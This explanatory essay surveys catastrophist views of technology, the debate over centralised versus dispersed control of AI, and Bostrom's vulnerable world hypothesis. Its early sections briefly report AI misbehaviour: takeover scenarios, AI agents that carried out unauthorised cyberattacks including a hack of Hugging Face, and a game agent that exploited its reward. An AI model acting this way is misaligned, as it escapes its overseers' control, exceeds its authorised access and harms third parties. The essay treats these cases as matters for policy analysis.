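# Catastrophist views of technology, the case for central control of AI, and the case against it

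## What do the two sides disagree about?

Catastrophists about technology believe that some inventions could cause a civilisation-wide disaster, and that governments should build policy around preventing it. This view is older than artificial intelligence (AI), and philosophers and engineers developed it with nuclear weapons, environmental damage and genetic engineering in mind. The term is not an insult, and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy chose it for his own position. In the 2020s much of the argument moved to AI, and central control emerged as a practical proposal. Under central control, one authority or a very few would decide who may build, hold or use the most capable systems.

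The catastrophist case starts from irreversibility. Societies usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, such as boiler explosions and aircraft crashes, but this works only if people survive the failure. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in October 2026, applies this argument to the law. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for extinction, so the law has to act beforehand through licences, independent tests and the power to halt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the worry to invention in general. Under his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will very probably devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's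 main AI agency, said in lectures in November 2026 that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks the world should probably slow down now.

Critics think this view misjudges how technologies enter a society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They regard AI as a transformative but controllable tool, comparable to electricity, whose effects will unfold over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society, and say people can intervene at many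 points along it. They call the worst AI scenarios speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Narayanan and Kapoor also think restricting powerful AI to a few holders would be unenforceable and would leave everyone exposed if those few failed. They do expect inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy to be serious problems, and they give these more weight than takeover.

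### The terms of the argument

In this debate, a catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of a civilisation. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people within a few years, but European societies recovered. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery. The philosopher Toby Ord defined it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The second example is a problem for advocates of central control, because a badly designed system for controlling AI could itself become such a tyranny.

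Misuse is when a person deliberately causes harm with the help of AI, for instance by having a model write phishing emails tailored to the staff of one company. Misalignment is when an AI system acts against what its developer or user intended, and it can happen without anyone meaning harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect points by circling the same targets and never finished the course.

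Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Christiano's example is a swarm of AI models that tries to overthrow a government and perhaps succeeds, which he considers possible as early as 2027. Writers also use the phrase more loosely, for incidents such as one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the meaning is unsettled, *Reframing AI loss of control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) examines what control of AI is and how people might lose it.

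Policy proposals often apply only to certain models. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so the list changes every few months. In December 2026 it included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi's *AI #195* described as level on one composite capability index. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A recent example is Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026) reported its release at the start of December 2026. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot recall the copies, and any plan for central control has to account for them.

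### Two questions and four combinations

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reduced the dispute to what he called the fundamental question, whether AI is normal. This question conflates two that people can answer separately: how large the risk is and how centralised the response should be.

The best-known estimates of the risk are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and conditions. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI carelessly. He hopes they will do better, but still thinks the risk is exceptionally high with realistic policies. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within a few decades, according to the Senate speech covered in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.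 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which could include outcomes less severe than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure because they think there are no similar past events or precise models from which to derive one.

Centralisation also comes in degrees. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor rank those who can control an AI system, from governments at the top down through model developers, application developers, and deploying organisations to users. A policy is more centralised the higher the decision-makers are in this ranking and the fewer of them there are. Policies at the same level can still differ. A ban and nationalisation both give the state the decision, but a ban is meant to prevent anyone from having the technology, while nationalisation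 gives it to the government.

People tend to answer the two questions together because different views of the danger suggest different defences. If the danger is a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, then humanity seems to need to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this would mean concentrating power. If the danger is people who use AI for their own ends, they argue, the defence is to prevent such concentration, often by making powerful AI more widely available. But the answers don't always go together. Someone can think AI extremely dangerous and conclude that no single body should be trusted with it. A government can also want command of AI for military or economic reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

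Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think the risk from AI is large and want strong central control. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that their September 2026 bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on the most advanced systems would stop until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go further and nationalize the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society cannot leave to oligarchs.

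Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, fears an AI catastrophe but wants power dispersed. In his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023), he wrote that AI is fundamentally different from earlier technologies and that human extinction through AI is a serious possibility. He distrusted plans to put one company, government or international body in charge of AI. Instead, he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence and leave power spread out, such as better protection against infectious disease and more secure software.

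Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, shares both fears but fits this position less well. He worries that companies will lose control of superintelligent systems. He told Burg and Jekielek (2026), in the interview *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*, that if companies keep control, a tiny group will hold more power than any group in history. Yet he wants the larger companies to be required to slow down, and since somebody has to impose that requirement, dispersing private power may take a fairly strong state.

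Narayanan and Kapoor see a smaller risk and favor a dispersed response, with several regulators rather than one, competition between developers, and open models. Adam Thierer does the same from a more free-market position. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for far-reaching political control, always on the ground that the technology is too powerful to go unmanaged. President Trump's preference for "self-policing" by the industry is harder to classify, because it keeps the decision away from the state but leaves it with a handful of very large companies, which disperses control only in a limited sense.

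Few people who think the risk of an AI catastrophe is low support central control, and those who come close argue from rivalry between states. The clearest example is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a programme to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at most mental work. The programme was modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission's strategic case did not depend on any view about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and anyone who expected an AI takeover would have trouble endorsing a race. The commission planned to work through contracts with private firms, so the state would have directed development without monopolising it.

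Strategic arguments can also start from the opposite view of AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI deeply wrong but grants that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that an abnormal technology makes it more important to avoid slowing down defensive work while adversaries speed up offensive work, and to keep the technology's direction under the control of the United States and its allies.

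In Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, too, the assessment of danger rose over time while the preference for decentralised remedies remained. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, it published a reassessment, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. The essay admits that the original paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test their models, and was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. It still recommends holding companies liable for what their agents do, and calls for investment in controls on agents and in defences against specific risks.

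### Where the catastrophist view comes from

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the catastrophist tradition its basic rule, which is that when forecasts conflict and humanity's existence is at stake, the worse forecast should get more weight. He argued that older ethics dealt with acts whose effects were near at hand, whereas modern technology affects the whole planet and the distant future, further than anyone can predict. People must therefore try to imagine the worst and learn from their fear of it. Jonas held that people may risk their own lives but have no right to risk the existence of humankind, and that humanity can do without progress.

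When Sanders told the Senate in December 2026 that he "would be rather safe than sorry", he was offering the same advice as Jonas, which is to weigh bad forecasts more heavily. But a remedy can also turn out badly. Jonas himself considered whether an autocracy might be better able than a democracy to impose the necessary sacrifices, and a reader who follows his advice could reasonably give more weight to the bad forecasts for autocracy too.

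Dupuy's *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Catastrophism", 2002) starts from a different obstacle, which is that people often know a disaster is coming but don't believe it. More information or a finer calculation of uncertainty will therefore not move them. Dupuy proposed that they treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and act so that it does not happen. He knew this sounds contradictory. A prophet whose warning succeeds will appear to have been wrong, and a disaster that people are certain to prevent stops frightening them. His model for how the approach might work was nuclear deterrence, in which the threat of annihilation has to stay real to keep the peace. The argument is about how people should think about the future, and accepting it does not require supporting a central authority.

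In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, compared the weapons of the twentieth century with what he expected from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, so in practice only states could build them. Joy thought the new technologies might require only knowledge and their products might copy themselves, so that a small group or even one person could do enormous damage. He proposed that people give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. He recognised that this would need verification like that used in arms control, but extended to commercial work. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied the same year that Joy had looked at the technologies in isolation from the societies that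 shape them. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about AI a quarter of a century later.

### Why the dispute became urgent in 2026

Until 2026 both sides argued mostly about systems that did not exist. Then AI agents carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the heads of the companies that make them began to ask for limits. Phillips reported that at the end of November Amodei announced Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence is allowed to surpass people. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned the same month that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

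Federal rules on AI remained voluntary. Six companies had signed an accord with Trump in September, and on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first review by independent board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). TechRadar reports in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* that Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control Congress, but the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), expects them to struggle, partly because Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

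## Could a single invention destroy civilisation by default?

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019) is the most exact statement of the catastrophist view. Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and nobody can put a ball back once it is out. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey, because they did moderate harm or mixed harm with good. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet. Bostrom thinks this is luck, because he sees nothing especially careful or wise in how societies have managed technology.

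In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states now have nuclear weapons.

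Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery independently. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people for possession after the first cities were destroyed, while extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious went on destroying more. In the pessimistic scenario, order would have collapsed and factions would have fought nuclear civil wars until nobody could build a bomb any more.

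The real world was closer to this than the cost of the Manhattan Project suggests. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calculated that the energy in a kilotonne of explosive yield costs about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. At least one American thermonuclear bomb cost less than that per kilotonne to develop and build. Nielsen also cites Ted Taylor, a designer of American nuclear weapons, who believed that little needed for a crude bomb was hard to get, apart from the plutonium. The scarcity of the material therefore protects people far more than the difficulty of the design does, and nobody in 1933 could have known that the material would be scarce.

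### What the hypothesis claims

Formally, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. The world also has limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

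Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures.

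The claim is conditional, so a person can accept it and still expect civilisation to survive if people change the default condition in time. Bostrom also believes that the general remedy is far stronger policing and global governance, but this is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable on the available evidence to be at all confident that it is false. Someone who thinks it equally likely to be true or false could agree with him. Nielsen names a rival position, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two. In a more recent interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom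 to Gulan*, Bostrom said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from a stage at which they could destroy civilisation.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Of the four kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom describes, only Type-1, or "easy nukes", requires malice. In a Type-1 case, a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. Greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

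In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), the danger comes from a few powerful actors with ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because neither could expect to find all of the other's missile submarines. This made striking first less attractive. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track and missile launches were very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have survived more or less intact, and fear of the other could have driven either side to attack. He lists AI among the technologies that might one day create such incentives.

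"Worse global warming" (Type-2b) requires no powerful actor. When Bostrom wrote, typical projections put warming by 2100 at 3 to 4.5 degrees if governments took no significant action. Had the climate been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the same emissions might have brought 15 or 20 degrees, though each driver or farmer would still have contributed very little. He illustrates the incentive with an action that saves each person a small part of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt that many people.

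The last kind, "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), is purely accidental. A high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter, and destroys the planet. The scientists are not reckless by ordinary standards. They would run the experiment even in a perfectly coordinated world, with no pressure from rivals, because they believe the benefits outweigh the risks.

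### Castle Bravo and the limits of calculation

An accident of this sort can happen only if experts overlook the danger, and the history of nuclear testing includes a real oversight. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it could not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. In their 1946 report on the question, the physicists still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

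In 1954 the United States tested an early lithium-based hydrogen bomb, called Castle Bravo. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8. According to Bostrom, they assumed that only the isotope lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction. Lithium-7 contributed even more, and the bomb released 15 megatons. The blast wrecked much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had allowed for error only in processes they already knew about, so their range depended on the same mistaken assumption as their central estimate.

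When a calculated risk is very small, most of the actual risk may come from the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a basic error, and in those cases the real chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

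A milder precedent from particle physics is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create a planet-destroying black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a lawyer's study of that fear, describes physicists repeatedly giving categorical assurances of safety, then quietly abandoning them when the science no longer supported them. The lawyer thought disaster unlikely and objected mainly that the people vouching for the collider's safety were not independent. The collider has since run for years without harm. Castle Bravo is good evidence that experts can miss an important physical process, but not that any experiment within human reach would destroy the planet. The Manhattan Project's scientists faced a question of that sort and answered it correctly.

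### How many people would use a black ball?

The easy-nukes scenario depends on the size of the apocalyptic residual, the share of people who would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. Bostrom finds it plausible that this share is more than one in a million, which in a world of 8 billion would be more than 8,000 people.

How much damage people would do with a destructive technology depends on how hard it is to use. Suppose, for illustration, that 8,000 people would attempt an attack if they could, that one in 100 of them is able to, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. Then 80 people try and 8 succeed. If only one in 1,000 is able to, 8 people try and the expected number of successes is 0.8.

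| Share of the 8,000 who can try | Attempts | Expected successes | Deaths per success needed to kill 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 8 | 150 million |
| All of them | 8,000 | 800 | 1.5 million |

If the eight attempts are independent, an expected 0.8 successes means a 57 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. One success is enough if the weapon is a germ that kills billions, whereas civilisation would survive the destruction of a single city. If everyone can use the technology, though, attacks on single cities could together reach Bostrom's threshold. Making a weapon accessible to ten times as many people has the same effect in this calculation as a tenfold rise in the number of would-be mass murderers, and weapons can change much faster than human nature.

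The arithmetic treats skill and malice as unrelated, but people who can do advanced biology may be less likely than others to want mass death, which would mean fewer attacks. The size of the residual can also change. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarian governments and ideologies enlarge it by radicalising people, so oppressive surveillance could add to it. This is a conjecture, which he illustrates with a character from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Bostrom thinks that halving the residual might cut the risk from easy-nukes technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to a billion, and across so wide a range a factor of two seldom changes the outcome.

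If technology is steadily putting more destructive power into fewer hands, the historical record should show it. In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper that he had not yet seen anyone produce data with such a trend, whether for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had compared weapons on an index of lethality. Sandberg found that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, that the heavier weapons needed big support teams, and that there was no strong trend in the damage small actors could do. A reader objected that thieves do not pay for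 a weapon's development, and claimed that many Soviet warheads were left unguarded after the Soviet Union collapsed. However, no group outside a state is known to have ever possessed a nuclear weapon.

A better answer to Hanson is that the hypothesis does not require a steady trend. In the easy-nukes story, a graph of deaths per attacker would have stayed flat until the week of the discovery. Hanson's data therefore cannot count against the hypothesis, but they cannot support it either, so the case depends on how plausible such a sudden discovery is. His challenge also applies only to easy nukes, because a graph of what lone attackers can do does not measure the risk of a nuclear first strike, runaway emissions or a laboratory accident.

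Hanson also worried that, as the legal saying goes, bad cases make bad law. For every unlikely disaster that more government might prevent, someone can imagine another unlikely one that it might cause, and he thought it very hard to compare the two.

### What does survival so far prove?

People have been inventing things for thousands of years without destroying civilisation. Bostrom attributes this to luck, and Ćirković objects that luck is difficult to prove. Historians of the Cold War have the same difficulty in judging whether the world avoided nuclear war by luck. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom also cites a 2013 estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was very low throughout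 the Cold War.

*A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to estimate the risk from the historical record using Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened. The rule starts by treating every proportion of black balls as equally likely. After n draws without a black ball, the chance that the next one is black is 1/(n + 2), so each further safe draw lowers it a little. The probability of at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1).

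If each year counts as one draw and invention began 10,000 years ago, the next century has a 1 per cent chance of a black ball, which in this post means extinction. If serious invention began only 250 years ago, the chance is 28 per cent. It is 62 per cent if each year of one person's life counts as a draw, and 90 per cent if each billion dollars of economic output counts as one.

The spread from 1 to 90 per cent comes entirely from the choice of what to count, so we can conclude very little from the safe record alone. The rule is also pessimistic, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the urn has no black balls. As a commenter pointed out, it therefore always predicts disaster in the end. The same commenter also gave a reason the estimate could be too low. Only survivors can look back, so people would see a clean record even if most civilisations like theirs had died. This matters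 a great deal for extinction but much less for Bostrom's threshold, since a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave billions of people to remember it.

A different argument from survival is that if a simple recipe for destruction existed, it would have come about by chance by now. Nielsen finds this reasonable in some respects but thinks it fails when somebody is searching on purpose. Water molecules, for example, can be arranged in so many ways that only a minute fraction have occurred by chance in billions of years, but an adversary who understood water well would go straight to the promising arrangements. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium dust, each grain thinly coated in oxide. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire and, from experience, would have every reason to feel safe. Once they knew enough chemistry to make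 a little oxygen and an intense spark, any of them could set the planet alight. Survival is therefore decent evidence against disasters that would have happened naturally by accident, but weak evidence about inventions that depend on new understanding.

### Do people draw blindly?

In the simple urn, every ball's colour is a surprise and no draw affects any other. Bostrom admits that this is unrealistic and suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, tying the balls for related inventions together with elastic bands, and replacing the single hand with a crowd of scuffling prospectors. The textures allow for a principle he calls differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

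Ćirković finds Bostrom's urn of inventions "quite suspicious" as a model of the real world. He asks why anyone would wait for a dangerous invention to appear and then police its use when they could look into the urn beforehand. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies and their connections, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches. Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising", and Ćirković responds by comparing the problem to repairing his car. The car has tens of thousands of parts, so the repair looks hopeless to him, but a good mechanic knows which groups of parts do what. He offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, not a refutation of them.

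The mechanic, however, learned from cars that had already broken down, and nobody can learn that way about future technologies. Ćirković replies that engineers can work out which techniques known physics allows, and that sceptics should have to show why a map is impossible. But Rutherford knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, and he would have left the crucial part of the map blank. A good map could also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can produce hazardous information, and Nielsen suspects that knowing what to look for may be most of what an attacker needs.

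Acting on a correct map would also be difficult. In his 1955 article "Can We Survive Technology?", the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the parts of technology are too intertwined to suppress only the harmful ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his remark that attempts to keep military science secret work for perhaps half a decade. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to leave a black ball in the urn permanently. But differential development only requires protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, and five years might be enough to finish a vaccine or a detection system.

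Restrictions can also stop the wrong people. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of an international ban on enriching uranium with lasers, which companies that want cheaper nuclear fuel would obey but North Korea might not. A commenter on the essay agreed that prediction is hard but thought that some cases are clear enough to act on. The commenter said that in unclear cases, people should learn more and meanwhile avoid speeding things up.

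### Would protection arrive in time?

Like Bostrom, the essayist rejects the idea that draws from the urn are independent. A virus that anyone can make is far less dangerous in a world that already has cheap vaccines and good masks, so the colour of a ball depends on what people have drawn before it. Nielsen makes the related point that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on people's immune systems as well as on the laws of physics. The essayist assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote somewhere in the urn, and concludes that people should draw as widely and as fast as they can. If they draw several balls at once, a danger and its antidote may come out together, and if the danger comes first, faster progress shortens the wait for the antidote.

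Drawing several balls at once helps only a little. In an urn of 100 balls with one black ball and one antidote, the antidote comes first half the time if people draw one ball at a time. If they draw ten at a time, the two balls land in the same batch with a probability of 9/99, which raises the chance of safety only from 50 to about 55 per cent. Speeding up invention is more promising because it shortens the wait for the antidote. If the antidote would arrive 20 years after the danger at today's pace, doubling the pace of all invention would cut the gap to ten years.

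But an antidote protects people only once it reaches them. The commenter pointed out that an attacker may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while a protective technology may have to work everywhere and all the time. If supplying the world with a vaccine takes ten years, faster research alone doesn't shorten that time, and it also makes the virus arrive sooner. The commenter granted that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which should help the defenders.

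The essayist answers that an antidote has to be cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both appear together. Against a virus that costs $5 per infection, that might mean vaccines at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents. With this definition, the only doubtful step in the argument is the assumption that every black ball has such an antidote. In support, the essayist suggests that there may be at least 500 million white balls for each black one. But having plenty of other inventions does not guarantee a remedy for a particular danger. Bostrom accepts that no protective technology may be possible for some weapons, and thinks this could be true of nuclear weapons. Differential development can then delay the danger, but the world stays vulnerable as long as people know how to build the weapon.

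## Does a dangerous technology require surveillance and world government?

If some dangerous inventions have no antidote, people have to prevent their use in other ways. Bostrom considers four: restricting the development of technology, changing the motives of those who might do harm, strengthening preventive policing within states, and strengthening global governance between them. He argues that the first two would protect civilisation only in part, which leaves policing and global governance. This argument by elimination can fail if he underestimates the first two options or overestimates the others.

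### Restricting technology

Bostrom counts scientific ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so halting technological development would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom has more hope for differential technological development, which means trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. This could work even if people eventually invent everything they can, because they might still influence the order of invention. He would discourage work on biological weapons and on any form of geoengineering that would let one person alter the climate. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

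Scientists sometimes defend dangerous work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that a scientist whose work didn't make a discovery happen sooner would be wasting time and money. If the work does make it happen sooner, the danger also arrives sooner, and even a month can matter. Suppose that, until a vaccine is ready, a new germ technology carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 1.2 billion people. Delaying the technology by a month, without delaying the vaccine, would save a million lives on average.

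The two kinds of research are hard to tell apart. The essayist who argued that every black ball has an antidote also warned that clumsy regulation would hold back antidotes along with dangers. Research on cheaper vaccines might make pathogens cheaper to produce, and rules against bioweapons might slow work on biosafety. The essayist would leave these choices to researchers and funders, because one laboratory's mistake does less damage than a government's and others can correct it. But voluntary restraint fails if a single laboratory does not comply. If each of 100 laboratories independently has a 2 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one publishes is 87 per cent.

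Even well-chosen research priorities would only buy time against a weapon that has no antidote, so Bostrom does not rely on them alone.

### Changing motives

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want mass destruction, might cut the risk from easy-nukes technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, assuming each order of magnitude in the number of attackers needed is equally likely. Suppose the residual is 8,000 people and all of them could use the weapon. Halving it changes the outcome only if between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers are needed. That range is one of the roughly 13 doublings between one attacker and 8,000, so it covers about 8 per cent of cases.

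This result depends on knowing almost nothing about the weapon. If people knew that the devastation would take 5,000 attackers, cutting the number of willing attackers to 4,000 would prevent it. Motives also matter more just after a discovery, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Bostrom thinks closer screening of those specialists could make a real difference for several years. Ćirković recommends deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarian movements, which governments could begin now without new powers of surveillance.

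Changing the motives of a few governments could be enough to reduce the danger between states. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Pollution is harder to prevent this way because billions of people would have to change. If people became willing to give up 2 per cent of their income to avoid doing harm, instead of 1 per cent, this would prevent only those disasters in which avoiding harm costs each person between 1 and 2 per cent of their income.

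### What policing and governance would add

Bostrom also considers narrower measures and finds that none works in every case. Governments can keep a discovery secret, but other scientists may make the same discovery. They can restrict materials, unless the materials are as common as glass and batteries. They can threaten punishment, but some attackers do not care what happens to them. The table applies his reasoning to the four kinds of vulnerability.

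| Danger | Redirecting technology | Changing motives | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Buys time | Little effect, except while few people can use the weapon | Essential | Essential if some states refuse to police |
| Safe first strike | Buys time | Could help a great deal | Uncertain, and might make war more likely | Essential |
| Worse global warming | Buys time | Helps in a narrow range of cases | Usually unnecessary, because states can punish polluters afterwards | Makes every state do its part |
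| Surprising strangelets | Helps only if someone suspects the danger | Little effect, because nobody means harm | Little effect, because the experiment is legal | Little effect, because the experts would still go ahead |

Some dangers call for both policing and global governance. If one release of a germ could kill billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares a state that refused such controls on grounds of privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. The global authority need not be a world government with a parliament and taxes, and he accepts that a dominant superpower could in theory fill the role by imposing controls in an emergency. Even together, policing and global governance would stabilise only "most" vulnerabilities, in his words, and would do little about a physics accident that nobody foresaw.

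### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

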